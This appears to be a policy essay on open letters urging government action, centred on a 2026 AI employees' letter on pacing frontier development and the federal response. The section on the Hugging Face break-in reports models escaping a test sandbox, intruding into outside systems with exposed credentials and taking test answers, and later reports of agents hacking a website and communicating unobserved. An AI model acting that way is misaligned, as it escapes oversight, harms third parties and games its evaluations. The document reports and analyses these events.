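|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein letter, 1939 | War in Europe, after he signed | No industry yet | Yes | Yes: a committee and small grants | Yes, through Sachs | Committee in 11 weeks |
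| Franck Report and Szilard petition, 1945 | No | No industry yet | Yes | Disputed by other scientists | No | Rejected; never delivered |
| Pauling petition, 1958 | Yes: fallout in 1954 | No | Yes | Only after negotiators left out underground tests | Through the United Nations | Partial ban after 5½ years |
| Berg letter, 1974 | No | Yes, from researchers | Yes | Yes: conditions on grants | Yes, to the NIH | Guidelines in 23 months |
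| CFC aerosols, 1974–78 | No | Divided | Yes | Yes: other sprays | Yes, in hearings | US ban after four years |
| Other CFC uses, 1985–87 | Yes: ozone hole | Yes, from 1986 | Yes | Yes: production limits, with substitutes expected | Yes | Treaty in just over two years |

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is direct access, which the four clear successes (all but the partial test ban) had and the 1945 appeals lacked. Better access might not have saved those appeals, though, because the Franck Report's proposal reached Stimson's advisers and they rejected it. The four successes also had a measure ready to adopt, while scientists disagreed about the one proposed in 1945. That fits Kingdon's theory, but it may partly be hindsight, because a measure looks more workable once a government has adopted it. Two of the successes came without an incident, so an incident was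 not necessary. The successful and failed requests were all fairly narrow, so it is unclear from these cases whether narrowness helps.

Six cases are far too few to separate the causes. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so six cases leave at least 26 combinations unobserved. The cases are also not independent, since Szilard was behind two of them and two others belong to the same dispute over CFCs.

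The historical cases are also famous, which makes letters look more effective than they are. Suppose scientists send 1,000 letters and officials act on 50 of them. If historians remember all 50 successes but only one in 50 of the 950 failures, they will know of 50 successes and 19 failures, and letters will appear to work 72 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Fame also depends on who signed. A similar letter to Roosevelt from an unknown physicist might have led to the same committee and been forgotten.

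A fairer test would start with a list of letters chosen before anyone knew their outcomes. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues did something similar for lobbying: they chose lobbyists at random and studied the issues those lobbyists were working on. No comparable study of scientists' letters seems to exist.

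## The July 2026 letter: its request, its signers and the incident before it

*Pacing the Frontier* had two advantages, and hardly any earlier appeal had either. It appeared a week after an AI company admitted that its models had attacked another company, and the letter's signers worked for the companies they wanted the government to help slow down.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a popular site where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it published *Security incident disclosure*, a report on an intrusion it had detected earlier that week. An autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, in many thousands of separate actions. Hugging Face did not yet know which model the system used.

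On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and a more capable unreleased model. During an internal test of their hacking ability, they had escaped from an isolated environment onto the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained answers to the test. OpenAI said they had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal".

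The damage was modest: the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and data. It had to rebuild some of its systems and reported the attack to the police. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names a second victim, Modal Labs. On 28 July, the day the letter came out, OpenAI said its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the attack.

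Sceptics could dismiss much of the earlier evidence that AI systems might evade control, because it came from experiments designed to provoke such behaviour. This attack had a real victim, Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Hugging Face published its report before it knew that OpenAI was involved, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI invented the attack to advertise its models. Fortune (2026) called the attack "the first significant autonomous AI hack".

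OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' refusals and told them to hack, so a sceptic could argue that they did the kind of work they had been given, on the wrong target, and that the lesson is to build better test environments. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded instead that AI safety "will be solved in the open". His company had tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used a freely downloadable model. The incident could therefore support stricter security, more open models or slower development.

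Members of Congress reacted to the incident before the letter was published. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that on 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that named the incident as an example. In 2024 Lieu had wanted to know what harm a law would prevent, and the incident gave him an example. Outside experts were also pressing OpenAI for details. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's technology think tank, wanted the industry to learn from the case "rather than blowing past it" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). The break-in had already put the problem on the agenda, so anyone who credits the letter with what Washington did next has to separate the effects of the two.

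The break-in probably did not cause the letter either, though it must have helped. Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development on 4 June, nearly eight weeks before the letter. The letter does not mention Hugging Face, and a week would be very little time to agree on a text across rival companies and collect more than 1,100 signatures. More likely, the organisers were already at work when OpenAI's disclosure gave hesitant employees a reason to sign and reporters a reason to pay attention.

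### What the signers asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* is a few sentences long. It says that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society "may need the option to buy time". It also says that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signers therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

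People could sign the letter without believing that AI was moving too fast, because someone who thought a dangerous acceleration was only possible could still want a way to handle it. The signers' public comments show how widely their views differed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown in the near future, or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a carefully researched plan to one improvised in a crisis. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, which the letter does not request.

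The choice of the verb "pace" mattered because it avoids the history of "pause", the word in the title of the 2023 letter, and covers anything from a brief delay to a long stop. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who had since joined OpenAI, signed with a mild version in mind. In a comment reproduced in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he describes a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's", which would be odd to call a pause.

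The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz went through the letter's wording in his newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He thought the drafters' best decision was to separate preparing for a slowdown from starting one. He also defended the reference to "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases", which he took as a pitch to the White House. The administration had been restricting new models for weeks, so officials could present the request as more of what they were already doing.

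The letter's omissions also made it easier to sign. It never mentions extinction or China, names no agency, budget or deadline, and does not say how fast is too fast or who would decide. Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher whose comments Mowshowitz summarises, noted that the letter also lacks evidence that would convince a lawmaker. Mowshowitz replied that adding either such evidence or a list of measures would have been a serious mistake.

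The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, soon suggested several possible tools. One would make companies devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. Another would require a company to produce a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough, before going further. Either would need someone to check it, and a company might accept one but object to the other. The signers had not committed to any of these options.

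Within a day, news coverage had lost much of the letter's careful wording, and a congressional aide who read only the headlines would have misunderstood what the signers wanted. CNN's Hadas Gold, in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote that staff had urged the government "to slow the pace" of AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

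### Who signed

The first widely reported count of signers was 1,134 on 28 July, in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Mowshowitz reported 1,224 the next day, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*. Most of the signers had therefore joined by launch day.

The table combines two counts from 28 July. The first comes from a saved copy of the list on *Pacing the Frontier*. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, made the second slightly later and compared the number of signatures with the number of employees shown on LinkedIn.

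| Company | Signers in saved copy | Share of all signers | Signers in Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 17% | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Others | 18 | 2% | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

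LinkedIn is an unreliable source for headcounts because some people leave an old job on their profile and others have no profile. The Google figure is even less reliable because the signers include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, while a headcount of 10,219 can only be DeepMind or something close to it. Google as a whole employs well over 100,000 people, which would put its share of signers below 0.2 percent.

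Inaccurate headcounts can't explain the gap between the shares of Anthropic and OpenAI employees who signed. OpenAI would need to have only about 3,570 employees, roughly a third of the LinkedIn figure, for its share to match Anthropic's. Anthropic's staff were much more willing to sign, perhaps because their employer had asked for nearly the same thing in June. That earlier request also makes their signatures weaker evidence that concern had spread than the 350 from OpenAI and the 62 from Meta.

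By Trask's count, about 4 percent of the 26,000 staff at the three companies had signed. That would be a poor result if all of them had received the letter and thought about it, but there seems to be no public record of how many did. Many of them sell software or run offices and may have no firm opinion about automated research, though the signers do include a recruiter and a content producer. Some staff may also have feared for their careers. Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 withheld their names from the public list, presumably in some cases because of that fear.

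Support was stronger among company leaders. The signers included Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, a newer AI company. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind, also signed. Notebookcheck adds Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* also lists signers from Microsoft and the French company Mistral. Mowshowitz thought SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, was the one conspicuous absence.

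The signers had help. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement. Encode was already lobbying Congress on AI. Sam Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill the day after publication that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. An official who hoped to hear from employees without the involvement of their managers or the usual advocates therefore had some reason to be disappointed.

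### What the companies endorsed

Signers commented in a personal capacity, and an engineer's signature doesn't commit anyone else. A company's endorsement carries more weight because management decides how fast the company trains models and which bills its lobbyists support. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter after it was published.

Anthropic was more supportive than OpenAI. It supported the petition outright, pointed out that its chief executive had signed, and told CNN that the tools should include "the ability to slow" frontier development. OpenAI wrote that acceleration "may be so high" at some point that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to government-led work. Neither company promised in its statement to slow down, open its training records to inspectors or back a particular law.

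The endorsers therefore gave up little, which makes their support weaker evidence that they were acting against their own interests. OpenAI also had something to gain from looking responsible a week after its disclosure. Altman may well have been sincere. According to Axios, he called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wanted light rules, so a senator could fairly have asked which position the company would spend money to defend.

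Google did not immediately respond to CNN's questions, and Meta declined to comment. But on the day that Meta's chief AI scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg told *The New York Times* that other labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", and that controlling the technology tightly would mean "abandoning our values". He also published an essay arguing that the safeguard against domination by a few companies and governments was to give everyone powerful AI. A chief scientist's signature was therefore not a reliable sign of what the company's chief executive would tell the president.

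### Whether the letter was too weak

Nate Soares of MIRI, who had doubted in 2022 that governments would make good use of a warning, went through the letter clause by clause and called it "decent by the standards of 2024". He objected that it opened by promising a better future. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, they would close it, and would not begin their joint statement with the better commutes it might bring.

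Soares's sharpest criticism is of the phrase "emerging risks". A casual reader will think of models that break out of test environments, while many signers mean machines that replace humanity. Better security and oversight might prevent such breakouts, but Soares does not believe that either would contain a superintelligent system, so he thinks the phrase makes the danger look more manageable than it is. He would have preferred the letter to ask for the option to stop.

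Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's version was better but defended the drafters, because the word "stop" would have lost them many signatures. He is probably right. Yet the heads of three leading laboratories had signed the much blunter 2023 statement on extinction, which contained no request. Executives seem to have been willing to describe the danger starkly or to ask the government for something, but texts in which they did both are harder to find.

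The letter's vagueness is also a problem in Washington, because an official can misunderstand the letter, agree with it and then fund better cybersecurity. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed it, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 percent, but nobody could guess that from the text.

### Whether the companies could slow down by themselves

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers answer that a company that stops alone merely falls behind. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

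Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose there are two companies. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gains 10 units and the other loses 10. If both do the same thing, neither gains on the other. Each company that races also adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each of them 100 units, an expected loss of 4 for each. One company's results are then:

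| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 0 | −14 |
| It races | +6 | −8 |

Each side does 6 units better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and finish at −8, although both would prefer to slow down together and finish at 0. An agreement that each could trust the other to keep would help, but telling them to behave better would not help much.

If each racer adds 12 percentage points of danger instead of 4, slowing down is better whatever the rival does. Against a slow rival, racing yields −2 and slowing down yields 0. Against another racer, racing yields −24 and slowing down yields −22. The better choice changes at 10 points, where the extra danger cancels out the commercial gain.

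Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, made essentially this argument in August. He thought the danger was already so great that the companies were no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and that if one laboratory stopped, others would find it easier to follow. Mowshowitz did not yet agree but was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. By then, more had come out about the break-in, including that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board. Most of the signers did not know this when they signed.

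Sinofsky's objection is therefore stronger the more seriously one takes the signers' warnings. An employee who thinks the risk is small can reasonably wait for an agreement, but waiting is harder to justify for one who thinks disaster is likely. The numbers also show why government might need to act sooner than any company would. A company counts only its own share of the losses from a disaster, and most of the people who would suffer own no part of the company.

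Companies can also act before the federal government does. Nolan notes that OpenAI had already committed in its safety policy to pause development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk, and that several outside experts thought the break-in might have reached that level. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the letter but wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. On 4 September, the lead drafters of three state laws on frontier AI went further and called on the laboratories to immediately set up an agreed system for pacing, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

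Antitrust law is an obstacle to that, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, suggested using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government give companies some antitrust protection when they make voluntary agreements for national defence. His version would pay for independent testing and set rules for coordinated delays. It would need a willing president but no new statute. The companies may be able to slow down a little on their own, but they can fairly argue that a long joint slowdown requires the government's help.

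### Who would gain

The AI Daily Brief listed regulatory capture among the first criticisms, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. One plausible mechanism is that if every frontier company slowed down equally, OpenAI and Anthropic would keep their lead, and if the limit also covered newcomers, nobody could overtake them.

The letter offers little support for this suspicion, because it proposes no licence, fee or test that a small company might struggle to afford. But it doesn't rule these out, and the drafters omitted the details that would settle the matter. Some signers shared the concern. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" and opposed regulatory capture. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would put control of AI into a few hands, but he signed partly because he expected rules invented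 in a crisis to be worse. The Next Web rightly calls the commercial motive "a charge, not a proven motive".

The harder objection is about China. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories paced themselves. Supporters have a good answer on the letter itself, which calls for an international effort because its signers agree that one country should not slow down alone. Some experts told Nolan that the United States and China could make an agreement like those on nuclear arms control, in which each side checks what the other is doing. Such an agreement would require research on how to check, so even someone who opposes slowing down now could support that research.

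That answer works less well once the tools exist. If China refused to take part, the same companies might press for a slowdown in the United States alone, and the letter does not say what should happen then. Chinese developers are also harder to monitor than a handful of American companies because they release many models for anyone to download. Hammond and Dylan Moore, an OpenAI signer, could both sign the letter but might not support the same treaty. Hammond would settle the competition among American companies first and leave what he called the "China question" for later. Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

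### The rival letter on open weights

Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, many of the industry's biggest companies sent Washington a letter with a different message. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July, defended models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download and run. Microsoft led the effort. Willison counts 235 companies and organisations among the signers, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI joined later.

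The signers argued that keeping a model closed does not make it safe, because a company's systems can fail in ways outsiders never see, and relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. Open models let many more people look for weaknesses. Willison reads the letter as an attempt to stop the government from restricting open models in the name of safety. Fear of such restrictions was reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5.

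Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter. Three days later it published its own position, warning that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than America's and that criminals could use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. It wanted a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs. The letter had defended distillation as a normal technique. Anthropic also said it had never called for a ban on open weights.

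The two letters do not strictly contradict each other, since one is about who should be able to use and inspect AI models and the other is about how fast the most advanced ones should improve. They conflict in practice because a developer who has released a model's weights cannot take them back or see what people do with them. Any system for pacing would need rules for such releases, which *Pacing the Frontier* does not address. OpenAI worded its endorsement with some care on this point, saying it hoped to work "alongside other labs and the open-source community".

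Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes Altman as "trying to occupy both sides of the divide". OpenAI could defend that position, because a firm can favour open models in general and still want a brake for the most dangerous ones. But OpenAI sells mainly closed models, and it gave up very little by signing one letter and endorsing the other.

Officials had nothing like the industry support that helped bring about the ozone treaty. In July 2026 two leading AI companies endorsed the idea of pacing, but Meta's chief executive attacked the thinking behind it. Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly all the leading AI companies, had signed only the other letter. Anyone in Washington who preferred not to act could still find plenty of support in the industry.

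One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter who sometimes talks to policymakers still thought such letters were very useful, because officials know they don't understand AI and a credible public signal helps them justify acting. Another expected the July 2026 letter to fail, arguing that employees can pressure their own managers, as OpenAI's staff did to get Altman reinstated in 2023, but don't have the same leverage over a government that doesn't want to share decisions about a military technology with other countries.

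## What the federal government did after the letter

The White House's direct response to *Pacing the Frontier* alleged that the signers had a commercial motive but did not address their request. The first AI news from Congress after the letter came on 29 July, the day after publication, when Senator Ted Cruz postponed until September his Commerce Committee's session to amend and vote on AI bills. The letter almost certainly had nothing to do with the delay, since senators had failed to agree on a bipartisan package, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, a law firm's summary.

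### Two bills that came before the letter

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure and five days before the letter, so it was not a reply to the letter, though anyone reading the news in August could have taken it for one. The FRONTIER Act dates from the same day, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, traces it to Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft of 4 June, which predates the break-in.

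The Kill Switch Act, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would have the Department of Homeland Security require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the department order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. The bill covers a system only if training it cost over $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Operators would have to report incidents within 15 days, and one that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. The slowdown would apply to a system already in use, but it would not limit how fast companies build the next one, as the letter's signers wanted.

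The bill might not have applied to the attack that its sponsors cited. It excludes incidents that occur during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents started inside a test. It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and one of the models was unreleased. A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents escaped, and that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. Two days is very little time to write a bill, so Lieu and Moran may have had most of it ready and added the incident as an illustration, which would explain the poor fit.

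### How the White House answered the companies' leaders

Congress did very little about AI in early September. Irwin (2026) noted in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the Senate was in recess until the 14th while new incidents came to light. Reuters had just reported that OpenAI's agents hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board, and that OpenAI officials had known for weeks without telling anyone. A few days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade".

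On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that Anthropic and its rivals had to slow down. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company, and asked the federal government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the promise. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also agreed with Amodei. Within seven weeks of the employees' letter, the heads of four leading laboratories had publicly supported slowing down.

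President Trump rejected the idea the next day. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told journalists at his Irish golf resort that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He allowed that "guardrails" were possible, but said "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. On 14 September he wrote on Truth Social that the claim that AI would destroy the world was a "hoax". According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), he also asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

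That question reverses the usual reasoning about endorsements against interest. An official who believes that regulation would ruin the companies should treat their request for it as strong evidence that they see a real danger. Trump seems to have reasoned instead that no industry asks for its own ruin, so something else must explain the request. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, supplied an explanation when he accused the companies of wanting a cartel. In the illustrative calculation about an official and a group of employees, this kind of suspicion removed most of a warning's force without disproving it, and the same appears to have happened here. Trump had also dismissed fears of extinction on 10 September, two days before the essay, so he was not weighing Amodei's argument with an open mind.

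Sacks added that companies needed no permission to slow down. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also said that companies worried about their own models can stop. Both are right about a company that acts alone. But Sacks's two points conflict, because a joint slowdown may need an antitrust waiver, which is a form of permission. Amodei had asked for a waiver because of the same danger that Sacks described. An administration that feared a cartel could have offered a narrow waiver, with the government taking part in the companies' discussions.

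### What the same White House did next

The administration did more in the following weeks than these remarks suggest. Axios reported that on 25 September, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel between the two governments for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), a briefing from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force in early October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 4 December the force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

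Only the talks with China resemble the letter's central request, that the US support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, and the resemblance is loose. Two governments that talk about AI incidents might later discuss how to check each other's training runs, and the letter's wording is broad enough that a generous signer could count the talks as a start.

There is little evidence that the letter led to the talks. The announcement came two months after the letter, but leaders' summits take a long time to prepare. The United States used the name "super intelligence" for the talks, without the word "pacing", and China called them simply an AI dialogue in its statement, according to Reuters. As for motives, Trump had said 12 days before the announcement that he wanted to stay ahead of China. A channel for incidents is also a more natural response to runaway agents than to a letter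 about the speed of research.

Amodei's request for outside evaluators, made 17 days before the signing, is a closer source for the accord than the letter, which does not mention auditors. The company leaders who signed the accord also helped decide its terms. They included Mark Zuckerberg, who had attacked the thinking behind pacing, and Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, had signed only the rival letter on open models. Their signatures therefore don't mean that the industry had agreed to slow down. AP notes that the accord left room for later regulation, but Trump has continued to encourage what he calls "self-policing".

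The 31 December deadline adds a date to a promise the companies had already made. Since the accord has no legal force, a company that misses the deadline presumably breaks no law. The administration might still act against it, because the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June showed that this administration can find legal powers when it wants them. A more basic weakness is that the accord set no common testing method, so six companies could each have an auditor check something different and all meet the deadline.

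### Stalemate before the election

By September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. On 9 September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed a Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents. They gave Hugging Face as their example. Senator John Kennedy was preparing his own kill switch bill, and Senator Josh Hawley had a safety bill. But senators said that none of this legislation was advancing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

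One obstacle to AI legislation was lack of time. The House had one week left before its campaign recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed. The other obstacle was the familiar dispute over state laws. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

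Safety groups responded as they had in June. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI and others wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal floor that would leave stronger state laws in place. They cited the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and "multiple whistleblower accounts" as their reasons for urgency (ARI 2026). They did not mention the 1,100 employees. Encode AI had helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier*, so the omission suggests its staff did not think mentioning it would impress senators.

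John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had also been working on a bill about catastrophic risk, but Hashim and Irwin thought in October that it was still a long way from a deal. That month Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". His support was a real gain for the idea because his committee was responsible for the FRONTIER Act, but he was responding to the danger of runaway agents and did not have to accept anything about pacing.

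The companies' conduct gave members another reason to hesitate. On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim is a sharp critic, and Anthropic may have circulated a weak bill because it thought nothing stronger could pass. Still, Anthropic, which employed nearly half the letter's signers, had endorsed the general idea in July and then proposed a weaker bill than Congress was already considering.

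### The new majority and the three bills of late autumn

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) thought that voters had put AI on the agenda, though people did not vote on AI alone, as the exit poll's wording also suggests. The party then began to argue about how to organise its work on AI. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee, complaining that there was "a perception that we haven't done anything". But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a House panel to protect their own jurisdiction.

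House members of both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran as co-chairs and more than two dozen members. Besides helping to write bills, its members plan to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system fails or someone compromises it, using their contacts in industry and intelligence to find out what happened. Advocates who want Congress to be ready for the next incident can now work with the caucus, although it cannot pass legislation or compel testimony.

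Members of Congress put forward three bills on frontier models within a month of the election. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Targeted News Service dates the full text of the SAFE AI draft to 2 December. The same week, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. All three bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have someone outside the company evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

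| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer |
| Republican sponsor | Not yet | No | Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Audits and disclosure, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Safety standards set by government |
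| Power to limit growth in capabilities | No | No | Yes |
| Stronger state laws survive | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows how much had changed since June, when sponsors thought they had to offer preemption to get safety rules. The election is the most likely cause, because it removed the majority that had wanted preemption most. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect put into law what the Trump administration was already doing case by case, so it is a smaller change than it looks.

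### The SAFE draft's limit on growth in capabilities

The SAFE draft comes closer to pacing than any earlier federal bill. It would let CAISI require a company to state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or bounds on the inputs used to develop frontier models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as allowing it to ban fully automated AI research.

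Suppose CAISI measured capability by the length of the software tasks a model could finish, and that this length was doubling every six months. If a bound allowed only one doubling a year, the tasks would become four times as long over two years instead of sixteen. A bound on inputs would cap something like the computing power used in training. Officials could measure that more easily, but it is a less reliable guide to danger because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power.

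Neither kind of bound would be simple to enforce. A company may not know how capable a model will be until after training, and a model that does poorly on CAISI's chosen tasks may be very good at something more dangerous. The signers had asked government to support the sort of research that would address these problems. The SAFE draft would grant the power first and leave CAISI to work out how to use it.

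Most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after enactment, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost immediately. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, CAISI could start setting bounds on 1 September 2028. If task length doubled every six months, as in the example, tasks would by then be eight times as long as at enactment. Wiblin thinks companies might fully automate AI research as soon as 2027, in which case the limit would take effect after the automation it was meant to control. Hashim and colleagues are right to call the 18-month delay the draft's biggest problem, although some delay is hard to avoid because CAISI would need to hire evaluators and write standards.

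Even with a shorter delay, CAISI might not set bounds, because the draft would permit it to do so but not require it. CAISI answers to the president through the commerce secretary, and Trump, who has rejected a slowdown, remains in office until January 2029. On the dates in the example, the power would take effect with less than five months of his term left. Without the delay, officials would have had the power for most of that term but would probably not have used it.

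The draft is also purely domestic, whereas the letter asked for an international effort. Limits on American companies might help bring about that effort by giving US negotiators something to offer China and experience in checking compliance. They could equally slow American companies while Chinese companies remain unrestricted, and the reporting on the draft isn't enough to tell which would happen.

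On 30 November, two days before the draft appeared, Amodei published a second essay with his own outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main points, including risk assessments before training, government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

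Such a wait would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. If each model takes 120 days to build and its builders need the previous one throughout, a company can produce about three generations a year, and a 90-day wait cuts that to 1.7. If AI speeds up the work until each generation takes 10 days, the company could produce 36 a year without the wait but fewer than four with it. However fast the work becomes, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year. In practice, a company could keep working with its older models while it waited, so the limit would not hold completely.

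This was much stronger than the bill Anthropic had been circulating in October. Amodei may have been moved by criticism of that bill, or he may have been reacting to new evidence. A November report by METR, which measures AI capabilities, had found that the pace of improvement at his company had doubled in a year. He also said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. If true, the delay was a sacrifice, unlike the company's endorsement of the letter in July. Casar replied that blog posts were nice but laws were better.

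### The votes a bill would need

Even if every Democrat supports it, a bill in the new Congress will need four Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a veto will require 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans. The House figure could fall to 28 if Democrats take all three seats left unassigned in the count of 259 to 173.

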